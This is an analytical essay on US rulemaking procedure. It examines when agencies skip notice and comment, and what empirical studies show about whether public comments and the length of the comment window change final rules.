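Rules about grants, benefits and contracts are also exempt from prior comment, but an agency can promise to consult on them anyway. The Department of Health and Human Services made that promise in 1971 and withdrew it in March 2025. That December, the Justice Department repealed civil rights regulations about practices with discriminatory effects. It claimed the exemption on the basis that the regulations applied to recipients of federal money. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that this stretches the exemption too far, since the repeal changed what counts as discrimination, not how the government administers grants. They had found no lawsuit challenging the repeal when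 they wrote.

Guidance is exempt from notice and comment because it is not legally binding, but agencies sometimes give the label to rules that look binding. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* (Bils, Carroll and Rothenberg, 2020) cites research by the legal scholar Kristin Hickman, who found that the Treasury avoided notice and comment for about half of its tax regulations by calling them interpretative. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an agency can also reverse an earlier interpretation without taking comments. A company that has built its compliance program around one reading of a rule may therefore have no formal chance to object when the agency adopts another.

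### How often agencies avoid prior comment

The fullest count is in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Using a sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 through 2010, GAO estimated that 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules had no prior proposal. Major rules are typically those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Among the rules without a proposal, agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of major rules and 61 percent of the others.

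Courts describe good cause as essentially an emergency procedure, but agencies cited an emergency for only 19 of the 92 major good-cause rules that GAO examined closely. For 36 of the rules, agencies said that a statutory deadline left too little time, and for 31, that Congress had already dictated the content. Many of the major rules distributed money, such as disaster aid, and skipping comment got it to people sooner. A legislature that gives an AI agency a very short deadline may in practice also be giving up the comment window.

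GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which covers January 2013 to January 2025, found 116 interim and 12 direct final rules without a prior proposal among 1,177 major rules, or about 11 percent. That share is two thirds lower than in the earlier count, but the two aren't directly comparable because the newer report leaves out rules that skipped a proposal under any other label. Interim rules alone, which allow a fairer comparison, fell from roughly 15 percent of major rules in the earlier period to 10 percent in the later one, even though agencies expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19 during the later period.

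The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025) counted 182 rules without public participation out of 591 (31 percent) at six agencies between January 20 and July 31, 2025. The group, which opposes the Trump administration's approach, presents this as a systematic exclusion of the public. Its total includes rules that agencies delayed or rolled back, so it is not directly comparable with GAO's. But 31 percent is not obviously high compared with GAO's older figures, and the case that something changed in 2025 depends more on the reasons agencies gave than on the number of rules.

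Bils and colleagues built a formal model of why agencies avoid comment when they have a choice. In it, an agency decides whether to claim an exemption, interest groups decide how much effort to put into comments, and a court reviews the result. A court that cares mainly about avoiding delay will approve an exemption even when it suspects that the rule is the worse option. An agency that finds consultation moderately burdensome will consult when its information supports the policy it prefers, but when the information is unfavorable, it will often claim an exemption and adopt the policy it likes less. In this model, agencies sometimes hold consultations mostly to confirm what they already want to do.

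The paper then tests the model on real agencies. Less skilled agencies avoided comment more often, which fits the idea that they find it burdensome, and ideologically extreme agencies avoided it less. The paper reaches no general conclusion about whether exemptions are good for society, since skipping comment reduces the burden but also loses information.

### The 2025 directive to repeal rules without comment

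In a memorandum on April 9, 2025, President Trump directed agencies to identify regulations that were unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without notice and comment wherever good cause allowed. He argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal. White House guidance in May applied this to rules whose unlawfulness was apparent to the agency itself.

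That April, a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that the plan might succeed in court, partly because of *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Some supporters of deregulation were wary. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* called the exception an alluring shortcut and advised agencies to use it only in the rarest circumstances.

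The main objection is that people may reasonably disagree about whether a rule is unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit said in 1982 that this question deserves notice and comment. In 2020 it allowed an agency to withdraw rules without comment after a court had found that the agency issued them improperly, but kept that exception narrow. Even an agency that is right about the law may be able to choose between repealing a rule and amending it, and commenters could have useful views on that choice. As a matter of existing law, the objection seems strong to me only where such a choice remains.

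 Where the law truly leaves only one option, comments have little to add.

Courts have hardly tested the theory, because few agencies have used it. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe some related shortcuts. The president ordered the repeal of a definition that limited water flow in showerheads, and a week later the Energy Department repealed it, citing only his order. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all showerheads already met the old standard. A challenge to a similar repeal, which opened an Atlantic marine monument to commercial fishing, was still pending in mid-2026.

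The administration has had mixed results defending other rules issued without comment. It lost on the main parts of the immigration appeals rule. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin struck down a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), he held that the fee was an unlawful tax and that the government should have taken comments, although another court had earlier upheld the fee.

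The EPA had more success with two interim rules of July 2025 that delayed pollution limits, one for oil and gas producers and one for iron and steel plants. It took comments afterwards and issued final versions in December. The D.C. Circuit then dismissed the challenges to both interim rules as moot, the second in July 2026. In the steel case, the court said it could no longer offer meaningful relief even if the EPA had lacked good cause. The interim rules therefore gave companies about five months of delay without prior public comment, and no court decided whether issuing them that way was lawful.

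### Whether later comments make up for the missing window

Critics of interim rules doubt that officials will listen once they have committed to a text. By then, officials have defended it in public and companies may have spent money complying with it, so changing it is harder than it would have been at the draft stage. One appeals court wrote in 1975 that taking comments after the crucial decisions is not the same as letting criticism shape them. Some courts later gave such comments no weight, while others accepted them if the agency could show it had kept an open mind.

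The Supreme Court rejected both approaches in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). Three departments had issued interim rules in 2017 that let more employers refuse to cover contraception on religious or moral grounds. They took comments and adopted nearly identical final rules a year later. A lower court took the similarity as a sign that the departments had closed minds. The Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act contains no test of open-mindedness. The interim rules had included everything a proposal must contain, the public had been able to comment, and the departments had given reasons for the final rules. The Court therefore upheld the procedure without deciding whether the departments had good cause to skip prior comment.

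GAO's older figures give some support to each side. GAO examined 123 major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies had some discretion over the content of 88 and invited comments on 77 of those. They issued a follow-up rule in 51 cases and changed the text in 31, most often in response to comments. In 2011, for example, the Department of Homeland Security dropped two requirements from a 2009 interim rule on screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to follow, but the original requirements had been in place for almost two years.

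In the other 26 cases the agency had published no follow-up by mid-2012. One of these rules, which defined a pre-existing condition for health insurance, had drawn 4,627 comments. GAO recommended guidance encouraging agencies to reply, but the White House budget office preferred to let each agency decide. A later analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank, found that agencies never replaced 69 percent of interim rules from the Obama administration and 82 percent from the first Trump administration.

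GAO reported in 2026 that agencies had invited comments on 99 percent of major interim rules, and presented this as an improvement on the 63 percent in the older study. Much of the difference probably comes from which rules were counted, since an invitation to comment is part of what makes a rule interim. It matters more whether agencies respond to the comments. *Little Sisters* and the EPA cases give them a reason to respond, because issuing a final version protects them from challenge, but an agency that nobody has sued has much less reason to hurry.

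### Bodies that vote in sessions

Treaty bodies and legislatures adopt texts by vote at a meeting, so they are more prone to same-session adoption than an agency that publishes rules in a journal. Many have a circulation rule, which requires a text to be available for some time before the vote.

| Body | Minimum interval | Who receives the text | Who can waive the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | Six months before the session that is to adopt an amendment | Member governments | The convention provides no waiver |
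| SOLAS, the ship-safety treaty | Six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers an amendment | Member governments | The treaty provides no waiver |
| New York legislature | Three legislative days in final form | Legislators | The governor, by a "message of necessity" |
| California legislature | 72 hours in final form | Legislators and, online, the public | The governor, in a declared emergency |

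These four rules protect the people who vote on a measure more than the people who will have to obey it, and none of them requires anyone to answer an objection. With six months' notice, a government can ask its ministries and industries what an amendment would mean and instruct its delegates, while a legislator with three days' notice has time to read a bill.

The climate convention's interval applies to amendments and new protocols, but not to the ordinary decisions that settle much of the detail. Governments can negotiate and adopt those at a single session. Even where the interval applies, the text can change after it is circulated. Governments circulated a long negotiating text in early 2015, well ahead of the Paris conference, but the agreement they adopted on December 12 was far shorter. Delegates could see from the earlier text which subjects were open, but they received the final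 wording only hours before they approved it.

A SOLAS amendment can bind a government that does not object after adoption. The amendment normally enters into force unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage. A government that misses a problem during circulation may therefore find it hard to stop the amendment later. The committee usually approves a draft at one session and adopts it at a later one, which leaves time to study it. The committee can still revise the wording at the second session, or avoid the interval by issuing non-binding guidelines.

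New York's governor can waive the three-day wait by certifying facts that, in the governor's opinion, require an immediate vote. The state's highest court decided in *Maybee v. State* (2005) that judges will not review whether those facts justify an immediate vote. In January 2013 the legislature used such a waiver to pass the SAFE Act, a major gun control law, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it the day after it was introduced. Legislators must still have the final text on their desks before they vote, but they may have only hours to read it.

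California's waiver is harder to use because it requires a declared emergency. Voters added the 72-hour rule to the state constitution in 2016, partly in response to "gut and amend", in which legislators replace the entire content of an existing bill late in the session. Legislators can still do this if the new text is online for 72 hours, because the bill has already served the separate 30-day wait after introduction, and may have had its committee hearings, with its original content. An organized lobby can read a bill and call legislators within three days, but most other people won't learn that the bill exists in that time.

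## Whether comments change final rules

An agency can change a rule after reading comments for reasons other than the comments. Between the draft and the final text, White House reviewers may ask for edits, a court may rule on a related case, staff may find their own mistakes, or a new administration with different aims may take office. Comparing the two texts can show that the agency set a later deadline, but not why.

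Comparing the proposed and final texts can also miss influence that outsiders had before the proposal was published. If an agency has already settled a company's objection by then, the company has no reason to ask for a change later. Officials may write a more careful draft because they know critics will read it.

Researchers rely on indirect measures of whether comments change final rules. The easiest to collect is how often an agency cites or answers a comment, but agencies have to answer significant comments whether or not they mean to act on them. Better measures are whether the agency made the change a commenter wanted, or whether words from a comment appear in the final rule.

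### The older studies

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied forty low-profile rules from four federal agencies and found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules but comments from others did not. Businesses also wrote 57 percent of the comments, compared with 6 percent from public interest groups, according to *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021).

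Wagner and colleagues also review research suggesting that most changes are small. In her 1998 case studies, Marissa Golden found only one rule in which comments led to a major change. William West interviewed officials who had worked on 42 randomly chosen regulations. He argued that agencies avoid fundamental changes after the draft because they have already invested heavily in it and because a big enough change could require a second round of comments.

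These samples were small because people had to read and code everything by hand. Mankad, Michailidis and Kirilenko (2019), in *On the formation of Dodd-Frank Act derivatives regulations*, point out that this led researchers to favor rules that drew few comments. Several studies covered only rules with fewer than 200 comments, and one left out any rule with more than 2,500 because collecting the data was too burdensome. These studies' findings may not apply to a controversial rule, such as a binding release standard for AI models.

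Mankad and colleagues used software to analyze 157 proposals that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, issued after the financial crisis. The proposals drew about 30,000 comments. Those from roughly the first year drew more comments than later ones and changed more before adoption. This pattern is consistent with comments influencing the rules, but it could also reflect the quality of the early drafts. The agency was moving fast, and many of those drafts relied on terms it had not yet defined. Rough drafts would attract more complaints and need more repair even if nobody at the agency read the complaints.

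Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examines 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million, and the study divides the comments on them into 708 issues. The agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues. They agreed to 54 percent of requests for clarification and 38 percent of requests for substantive changes, but accepted only 29 percent of economic arguments and 14 percent of legal ones. Issues raised by many people got longer replies than issues raised by one person, but were no more likely to produce a change.

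Legal objections drew the longest replies and the fewest changes, probably because those replies also serve as the agency's defense in court. A lawyer who writes such a comment may not expect to persuade the agency. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research on organized interests whose massive comments seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later litigation.

Shapiro cautioned that the 42 percent may overstate the influence of comments. Agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can give some of it up when people complain. A comment would then appear to win a concession the agency had planned from the start. Agencies may also grant requests that leave the core of the rule unchanged, which lets them look responsive.

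### Counting obligations instead of rules

A final rule almost always differs from its draft in some way, so asking whether "the rule" changed reveals little. Recent studies use software to break rules into regulatory obligations, which are single commands about what someone must, must not or may do. A long rule can contain hundreds, and the agency can keep, edit or drop each separately.

Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compares 954 proposals with their final versions, using documents from 2016 to 2026. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations reached the final rule in recognizable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 were modified, and the final rules added about 6,700 new ones. Leahey concludes that notice and comment works more like a filter than line-by-line editing.

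Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, built a much larger dataset of 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies over the same years. In the 6,954 dockets where they could compare a proposal with a final rule, they found that 57 percent of the proposed provisions survived.

Both figures can be right because the studies define survival differently. Leahey's software splits a sentence into an actor, a verb such as "must", an action and an object, then looks for a similar structure in the final rule. For example, a draft might read "The operator must inspect the equipment every month" and the final rule "Equipment must undergo inspection by its operator every month." The duty is the same, but the grammar differs enough that the software might count one obligation as lost and another as new. Spangher and colleagues used language models to compare meaning, and their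 method would probably match the two sentences. Leahey acknowledges that his method measures wording, but notes that a court may read a heavily reworded duty differently.

The samples also differ. In Leahey's data, the survival rate was about 57 percent at the Treasury and 19 percent at the Interior Department, so the mix of agencies alone can change an average substantially. For the same reason, a new AI regulator may not behave like the agencies researchers have studied most.

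Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, provide a third set of figures, from 29 EPA rulemakings.

| Study | Texts compared | How the software matched obligations | Matched in some form | No match found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs from many agencies | Grammatical structure | 32% | 68% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 dockets from many agencies | Meaning, with a language model as judge | 57% | 43% |
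| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings | Text similarity, with a low bar for a match | 98% | 2% |

The range from 32 to 98 percent reflects differences in the software more than differences in what the agencies did. Fan and Yao's threshold for a match was low enough that two sentences on the same subject could often meet it, so they probably undercounted removals, while Leahey probably overcounted them. When Fan and Yao also required a matching obligation to sit in the same numbered section of the final rule, the share they classed as substantively modified rose from 27 to 62 percent. They judged the higher figure implausible because EPA often renumbers sections between the draft and the final rule.

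The share of obligations that agencies left unchanged is more stable. Spangher and colleagues' counts imply that agencies kept 49 percent of proposed provisions as they were, and Fan and Yao's imply 48 percent at EPA. Agencies therefore seem to keep about half of a typical draft's obligations more or less as written.

What happens to the other half is less certain. In the larger dataset, removals outnumbered modifications by more than five to one, which seems to support Leahey's filter. But agencies also added 71,857 provisions, about as many as the 70,279 they removed. The same pattern would appear if the software had counted many rewritten provisions as both removed and added.

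Software can also underestimate the effect of small edits. Fan and Yao read 150 pairs of obligations without seeing the software's labels and judged whether the new wording would require a regulated company to behave differently. In the group most important to their analysis, the software had classed 58 obligations as lightly edited. After the human reading, only 15 belonged in that category, mostly because changing a few words had altered what companies had to do.

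### How often agencies do what commenters ask

Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 cases in which their software had linked a comment to a provision that the agency had modified or added. They then used a language model to compare each comment with the text before and after the change. For modified provisions, the agency had adopted the commenter's wording in 10.8 percent of cases and addressed the concern in its own words in another 11.8 percent. For added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. Across the whole sample, the agency had rejected the suggestion in 35 percent of cases.

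These percentages cover only matched comments on provisions that changed. They exclude all comments on provisions the agency left unchanged, so the success rate for comments in general must be lower. But a provision may have received several comments when only one of them shaped its wording, so commenters could have affected a larger share of the changed provisions than the percentages suggest.

A human reader checked 51 of the cases the model labeled as direct borrowing and agreed with the label in 80 percent. The reader also found borrowed language in most of the 19 cases from other categories, so the model's count of borrowing doesn't seem too high.

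Borrowed wording is probably the best evidence in any of these studies that comments cause changes in rules. When a specific phrase is missing from the draft but appears in a comment and then in the final rule, coincidence is a weak explanation. The pattern also fits what agencies wrote in response to comments. A comment's wording appeared in the rule 74 percent of the time when the agency said it agreed with the comment, and 2.6 percent of the time when it disagreed.

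A final rule can adopt a commenter's wording without changing its policy. In one of the paper's clearest examples, the final text of an aviation rule follows a commenter's reference to a particular procedure in a Bombardier service bulletin. A correction like that matters to the people who maintain the aircraft.

The dataset's total size also overstates the amount of evidence on responsiveness. Of the 42.3 million comments, 30.6 million went to the Federal Communications Commission, and Spangher and colleagues did not run their matching on those. About 8.3 million of the rest had usable text. The matching method covers only commands, so it can miss a comment that disputes the science or reasoning behind a rule.

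Alexander Love's article *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examines the comments that agencies cited in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracks changes in the binding text. According to Fan and Yao's summary, about two-thirds of the citations came with no responsive change. Not all of these are refusals, since an agency may cite someone who liked the draft or answer a criticism by improving its explanation. Still, the finding seriously weakens any study that treats a citation as a sign of influence.

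Agencies changed the text for about a third of the comments they cited. Shapiro found a similar share, 38 percent, for substantive requests, and Spangher and colleagues found that agencies expressed full or partial agreement with 36 percent of the comments they answered. The three studies count different things, so some of this similarity may be coincidence, but they suggest that agencies concede something on roughly a third of the points they discuss. Most comments are not discussed at all. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18 percent of comments to any reply.

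### Whether obligations that draw comments change more

Fan and Yao's study comes closest to testing whether attention from commenters leads to revision. They selected 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, some at random and some because they had drawn unusual attention. Seven produced no obligations the software could use, mostly because the documents contained no new binding commands. The other 29 contained 12,243 proposed obligations, which Fan and Yao compared with public comments.

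Commenters addressed only 684 of these obligations, or 5.6 percent, and 168 drew comments from five or more commenters. EPA revised 69.0 percent of those 168, compared with 51.5 percent of all the others.

The gap of 17.5 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance, but the cause is unclear. Comments on an obligation may lead EPA to revise it, or people may comment more on controversial rulemakings, which EPA revises heavily anyway. To separate these explanations, Fan and Yao compared heavily addressed obligations only with others in the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily addressed ones, but the margin of error ran from 0.83 (slightly lower odds) to 2.87 (nearly triple). The data are therefore consistent with either a substantial effect or none.

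EPA did not seem to base its revisions on the number of supporters and opponents either. It revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those that had at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. If EPA had gone by those numbers, one would expect it to revise opposed obligations more often than supported ones. The comparison is rough, though, because some obligations had both supporters and opponents.

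Most of the obligations that EPA revised had drawn no comments. EPA revised about 6,300 obligations, but commenters had addressed only 684, so at least 89 percent of the revised obligations had drawn none. Commenters had addressed three of the 210 obligations that EPA dropped.

This looks very damaging to the idea that comments drive changes, but I would not lean on it too heavily.

The main reason is that much of the comment text was missing. More than half of the comments EPA receives consist only of an attached file, which is how many organizations send their detailed analysis. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 attachments, but they could still analyze only about a third of the comments in their 36 rulemakings. Long technical letters in files the software never read may well have discussed some of the obligations that "nobody addressed."

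The method also looks for comments about particular obligations. If a letter persuaded EPA that its whole approach was wrong, and EPA rewrote forty obligations as a result, the software might attribute few or none of those changes to the letter.

The pattern changed over time. For rules proposed from 2010 to 2012, EPA revised obligations that drew heavy comment more often than others, by 35 percentage points, but for rules proposed from 2019 to 2022 it revised them less often, by 18 points. The later group contains only four rulemakings, so the reversal may be noise.

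Fan and Yao think the important inequality arises before the agency responds to comments. To influence an obligation, a person has to find it in a long draft, work out its practical effect and write a specific objection before the deadline. Organizations are usually better equipped for this than individuals. The argument is plausible, but the study's evidence is thin, because Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organization had sent it. Under a stricter method of guessing, organizations were the majority of commenters on only 4 of 111 obligations that many comments addressed, too few to support a comparison.

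### Mass comment campaigns

In a mass comment campaign, an organization supplies a text and its supporters send it to the agency with few or no changes. Spangher and colleagues grouped 10.8 million comments by near-identical wording and found 424 groups of at least a thousand comments, which together made up a fifth of the total. The largest group contained about 98,000 copies, sent to the Interior Department in 2017 during its review of national monuments.

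The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality proceeding drew far more comments, about 25 million. Most came from campaigns, and some were automated or used false names. Campaigns can vary the wording of each letter, which defeats software that looks for near-copies, so the true share of campaign mail may be higher than a fifth.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) compares 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organizations, all on 21 EPA proposals from 2012 to 2016. EPA acknowledged 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the organizations' comments. But on average, it referred to an organization's comment 14 times and to a campaign three times.

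The researchers also checked whether EPA's changes matched what commenters had asked for on five points, including deadlines, monitoring and which businesses the rule covered. The match rate was 42 percent for organizations and 26 percent for campaigns.

Some of that gap may come from what people asked for rather than how they asked. Campaigns by advocates of regulation mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter duties or more time. Shapiro's results suggest this explains only part of the gap, since agencies in his sample rejected 65 percent of requests for stricter rules and 59 percent of requests for looser ones.

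A simpler explanation is that campaign letters contain less for an agency to use. They averaged 223 words in the EPA study, and Holm and Goodwin report that individuals' mass comments tend to offer little new information. Agencies are not supposed to decide by the number of comments on each side, so ten thousand copies of a letter add no argument beyond those in the first. Fan and Yao's results fit this explanation, since the gap in revision rates grew from 17.5 to 21 points when they counted each form letter once instead of counting every copy.

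Campaigns may still influence rules indirectly. For *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord hand-coded a random sample of rules to see whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought. The project's *Chapter 5 Conclusion* argues that campaigns are most likely to influence agencies by attracting members of Congress, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side win more often. However, a prominent issue could attract campaigners and politicians independently, which makes it hard to tell how much the campaign contributed.

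A letter from a powerful politician does not guarantee attention either. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied congressional comments on proposals by the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2010 to 2022. The agency cited well-argued letters more often, but did not favor committee chairs or members of the majority party. Love's warning applies here because Kinnard measured citations, which show which letters the staff thought worth mentioning, not whether those letters changed a rule.

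Some evidence suggests that the number of commenters matters in some circumstances. In an early draft, Judge-Lord finds that rules are more likely to change when more groups and individuals raise concerns about climate change, even after accounting for how much attention the rule received. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed by Grossmann in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, says she found that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organizations. Such a coalition may know more than any one member, or officials may see from its breadth that the objection extends beyond a single industry.

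### What can be said about cause

None of these studies resembled an experiment in which some drafts receive comments and otherwise identical drafts do not. Comparing ordinary rules with those that skipped the comment period would not isolate the effect of comments, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

There is good evidence that comments sometimes change final rules. Agencies sometimes copy commenters' words into binding rules after saying that they agree with the commenters. How much of the total revision comes from comments is unknown, but Fan and Yao's results make it unlikely that pressure on individual obligations explains most of it. There is little evidence that sending more copies of the same argument helps.

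Outsiders probably have much of their influence before the draft is published. Wagner and colleagues cite one set of EPA air pollution rules in which industry contacted the agency an average of 84 times before each proposal, while public interest groups were largely absent. A company that got what it wanted in those conversations would appear in a later study to have changed nothing. In their own research on 125 rules from three agencies, Wagner and colleagues found that officials took outsiders' views seriously both before and after the formal comment stage.

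With same-session adoption, outsiders could influence a rule only through those early conversations. In their sample, Spangher and colleagues found commenters' language most often in provisions that agencies added after the proposal. A body that adopts its draft in the session where it is proposed has no chance to add such provisions.

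## What the length of the window changes

Comments sometimes change final rules, but that does not show that a 60-day window changes them more than a 30-day one. The drawbacks of the extra month are fairly easy to estimate, but its benefits are much harder to estimate, and the best-documented case, at the SEC, has several possible explanations.

### Speed

A study in The Regulatory Review examined 361 major US rules that agencies completed between 2006 and 2014. Agencies had extended the comment window for 88 of them. The median time from a rule's first entry in the government's published agenda of planned rules to its final text was 795 days for those 88 rules and 351 days for the others. Rules with extensions also missed their scheduled publication date by a median of 49.5 days, compared with seven for the rest.

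Extensions of 30 to 60 days can't by themselves explain most of the 444-day gap. According to the study, extensions are a symptom of delay rather than its cause, because the rules that receive them are often controversial, expensive or subject to intense litigation. The study covers only extensions, so it cannot show what happens when an agency sets a longer window from the start.

Scholars also disagree about whether procedure slows rulemaking at all. Since about 1990, some legal scholars have argued that American rulemaking has "ossified" because courts, Congress and the White House have added so many duties that agencies take years to issue rules or stop trying. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article arguing the opposite, based on what appears to be the same set of 361 rules. The median time from first notice to final rule was 401 days. Agencies finished 46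 percent of the rules in under a year, and only 11 percent took more than five years. Cato favors more barriers to regulation, which gives it a reason to describe the existing ones as low.

The median rule took just over a year at the office that runs Medicare and two and a half years at the Environmental Protection Agency's air office, while four workplace safety rules took a decade on average. All these agencies take comments, so the comment window probably explains little of the difference in speed.

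*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found a clearer slowdown by looking further back. It compared rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990, before and after ossification had supposedly begun in 1976. In the earlier period, the department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them. In the later one, it finished about 40 percent in that time and 65 percent within a year. But it did not abandon more proposals than before, and its annual output rose by more than half.

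The department also explained its rules better. The average final rule from its National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun answering comments at length. In 1959 it could answer them with a sentence saying that it had considered all relevant matters. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was weak, and the law professor Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. The dispute is partly about how long is too long for a rulemaking, and partly about rules that agencies never propose because they expect trouble, which a count of proposals leaves out.

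Whoever is right, the window accounts for little of the time a rule takes. Lengthening it from 30 days to 60 would add about 7 percent to a rule that takes 401 days. The actual delay may be somewhat longer. Potter points out in *Writing the Rules of the Game* (2014), a dissertation on how agencies use procedure, that a longer window gives organizations time to mount mass campaigns, and staff then have to deal with the letters. Even so, an AI regulator in a hurry could save far more time in drafting, internal review and replying to comments.

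### The SEC's short windows

Gary Gensler became chair of the SEC in 2021. Layne counts 52 proposed rules in Gensler's first two and a half years, compared with 35 under Jay Clayton and 28 under Mary Jo White, two earlier chairs. Comment windows averaged 47 days over Gensler's first three years, nearly 20 percent shorter than under previous chairs.

The early comment periods were even shorter. In January 2022 the Cato Institute counted eight periods of 30 days, five of 45 days and two of 60 days, and noted that most overlapped with major holidays. The SEC's four latest proposals at the time ran to 787 pages and contained more than 281 questions for the public.

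Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner, had argued a month earlier in the SEC's *Rat Farms and Rule Comments* (2021) that 30 days is typically too short and that 90 would suit complicated proposals, or periods when many proposals are open at once. Her title refers to colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail and some residents began breeding rats. She wrote that a shrewd commenter with enough time could have predicted this.

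McHenry and Toomey (2022), senior Republicans in the House and Senate, then complained to Gensler that most of his proposals had allowed fewer than 60 days. In September twelve Senate Democrats also criticized the short periods in a private letter, which the law firm Cooley (2022) described after it became public. According to Layne, they wanted enough time to study both each proposal and how the proposals would interact. Criticism from both parties suggests that the problem was more than Republican dislike of the agenda, although 25 industry associations had also been making the same complaint since April.

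Gensler's first defense of the SEC's 30-day comment periods misstated the law. *Gensler defends 30-day comment periods for SEC proposals* (InvestmentNews, 2022) reports that he told financial executives in January 2022 that Congress had set the period at 30 days. He added that public feedback mattered but that it was "also really important to move on".

Gensler had a better argument for counting from the day the SEC posts a proposal on its website, because the agency accepts comments from then on. The official window opens only when the Federal Register publishes the text. Thomson Reuters (2022) reported that Gensler put the gap at usually about two weeks and sometimes four. Better Markets (2022), a group that favors stronger financial regulation, agreed that the longer period is the relevant one, since people now learn of proposals online.

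The SEC also began allowing more time. In *Testimony by Chair Gensler Before the U.S. House of Representatives* (2023), Gensler said that since January 2022 people had always had at least 60 days to comment after a proposal was posted on the SEC's website. The average over two years was 70 days, and the SEC had reopened 18 rules for further comment. Those 18 probably include some that the SEC reopened in 2022 because a technical error had affected its receipt of comments.

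The averages of 47 and 70 days are compatible because they start from different dates. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Observations on the SEC's Rulemaking Process* (2025), an audit of the years 2018 through 2022, found that proposals appeared on the agency's website about 28 days before official publication. But earlier chairs' proposals also appeared online first. If the gap was the same for them, counting from the website posting would reduce the shortfall under Gensler from nearly 20 percent to about 13 percent. This calculation relies on the 47-day average, which is an estimate by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, according to its *House Committee on Financial Services Subcommittee on Capital Markets*.

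There is less evidence on the effects of the shorter windows. In October 2022 the SEC Office of Inspector General reported concerns from managers at the agency, who thought they "may not have received as much feedback" because of either the shorter windows or the shorter time for drafting. Some also thought that the aggressive agenda left staff less time for research and increased the risk of lawsuits, but none identified an actual error. McHenry and Toomey treated the report as confirmation that short windows had harmed the quality of comments, a stronger claim than the managers had made.

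The number of proposals could explain a drop in feedback just as well. The SEC proposed 26 rules in the first eight months of 2022, more than twice as many as in 2021, and had trouble hiring people with rulemaking experience, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Chair Takes Heat for Agency's Continuing Workforce Challenges* (2022). A trade association reviewing several long proposals at once might have written less about each, even with 60 days for every one.

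The deadlines were also less strict than they appeared. The 2025 audit found that 88 percent of final rules received comments after the official window closed, and officials told the auditors that staff considered all the relevant ones. A large law firm knows this, but a small business that has missed the date may assume it is too late to comment. Short windows may therefore do the most harm to people who believe the deadline is final, although nobody seems to have measured this.

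The audit offers only indirect evidence about the quality of the rules. Of 197 staff who had worked on economic analysis and answered the auditors' survey, 95 said there was limited time to obtain and study data, but they were describing the agency's own schedule, not the public comment period. By August 2025 no court had struck down a rule adopted from 2018 through 2022 because of its economic analysis, although two appeals courts had questioned the analysis behind SEC actions in 2023. One of those actions, a rule on share buybacks, had been proposed with a 45-day comment window, but a single flawed analysis can't show that the window caused the flaws.

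The closest evidence from other agencies also concerns haste in general and does not isolate the effect of the comment window. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, which examines health care and homeland security rules, finds that statutory deadlines and top-down directives make agencies less able and less willing to do good economic analysis.

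### Why agencies choose the windows they do

Agencies choose the length of a window with the particular rule in mind, so rules with short windows differ in other ways from rules with long ones. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Potter gathered 5,090 proposals that 24 agencies issued from 2000 through 2010. The windows ranged from 6 to 211 days and averaged 58, longer than the average in Balla's smaller sample. She estimated how the length varied with each of several circumstances, holding the others constant.

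| Circumstance | Change in window, all proposals | Change in window, significant proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Agency furthest from Congress in ideology, compared with closest | 3.2 days longer | 5.2 days longer |
| Longest rule text, compared with shortest | 18 days longer | 17 days longer |
| Deadline set by statute | 6.9 days shorter | 7.4 days shorter |
| Deadline set by a court | 5.8 days longer | No clear difference |
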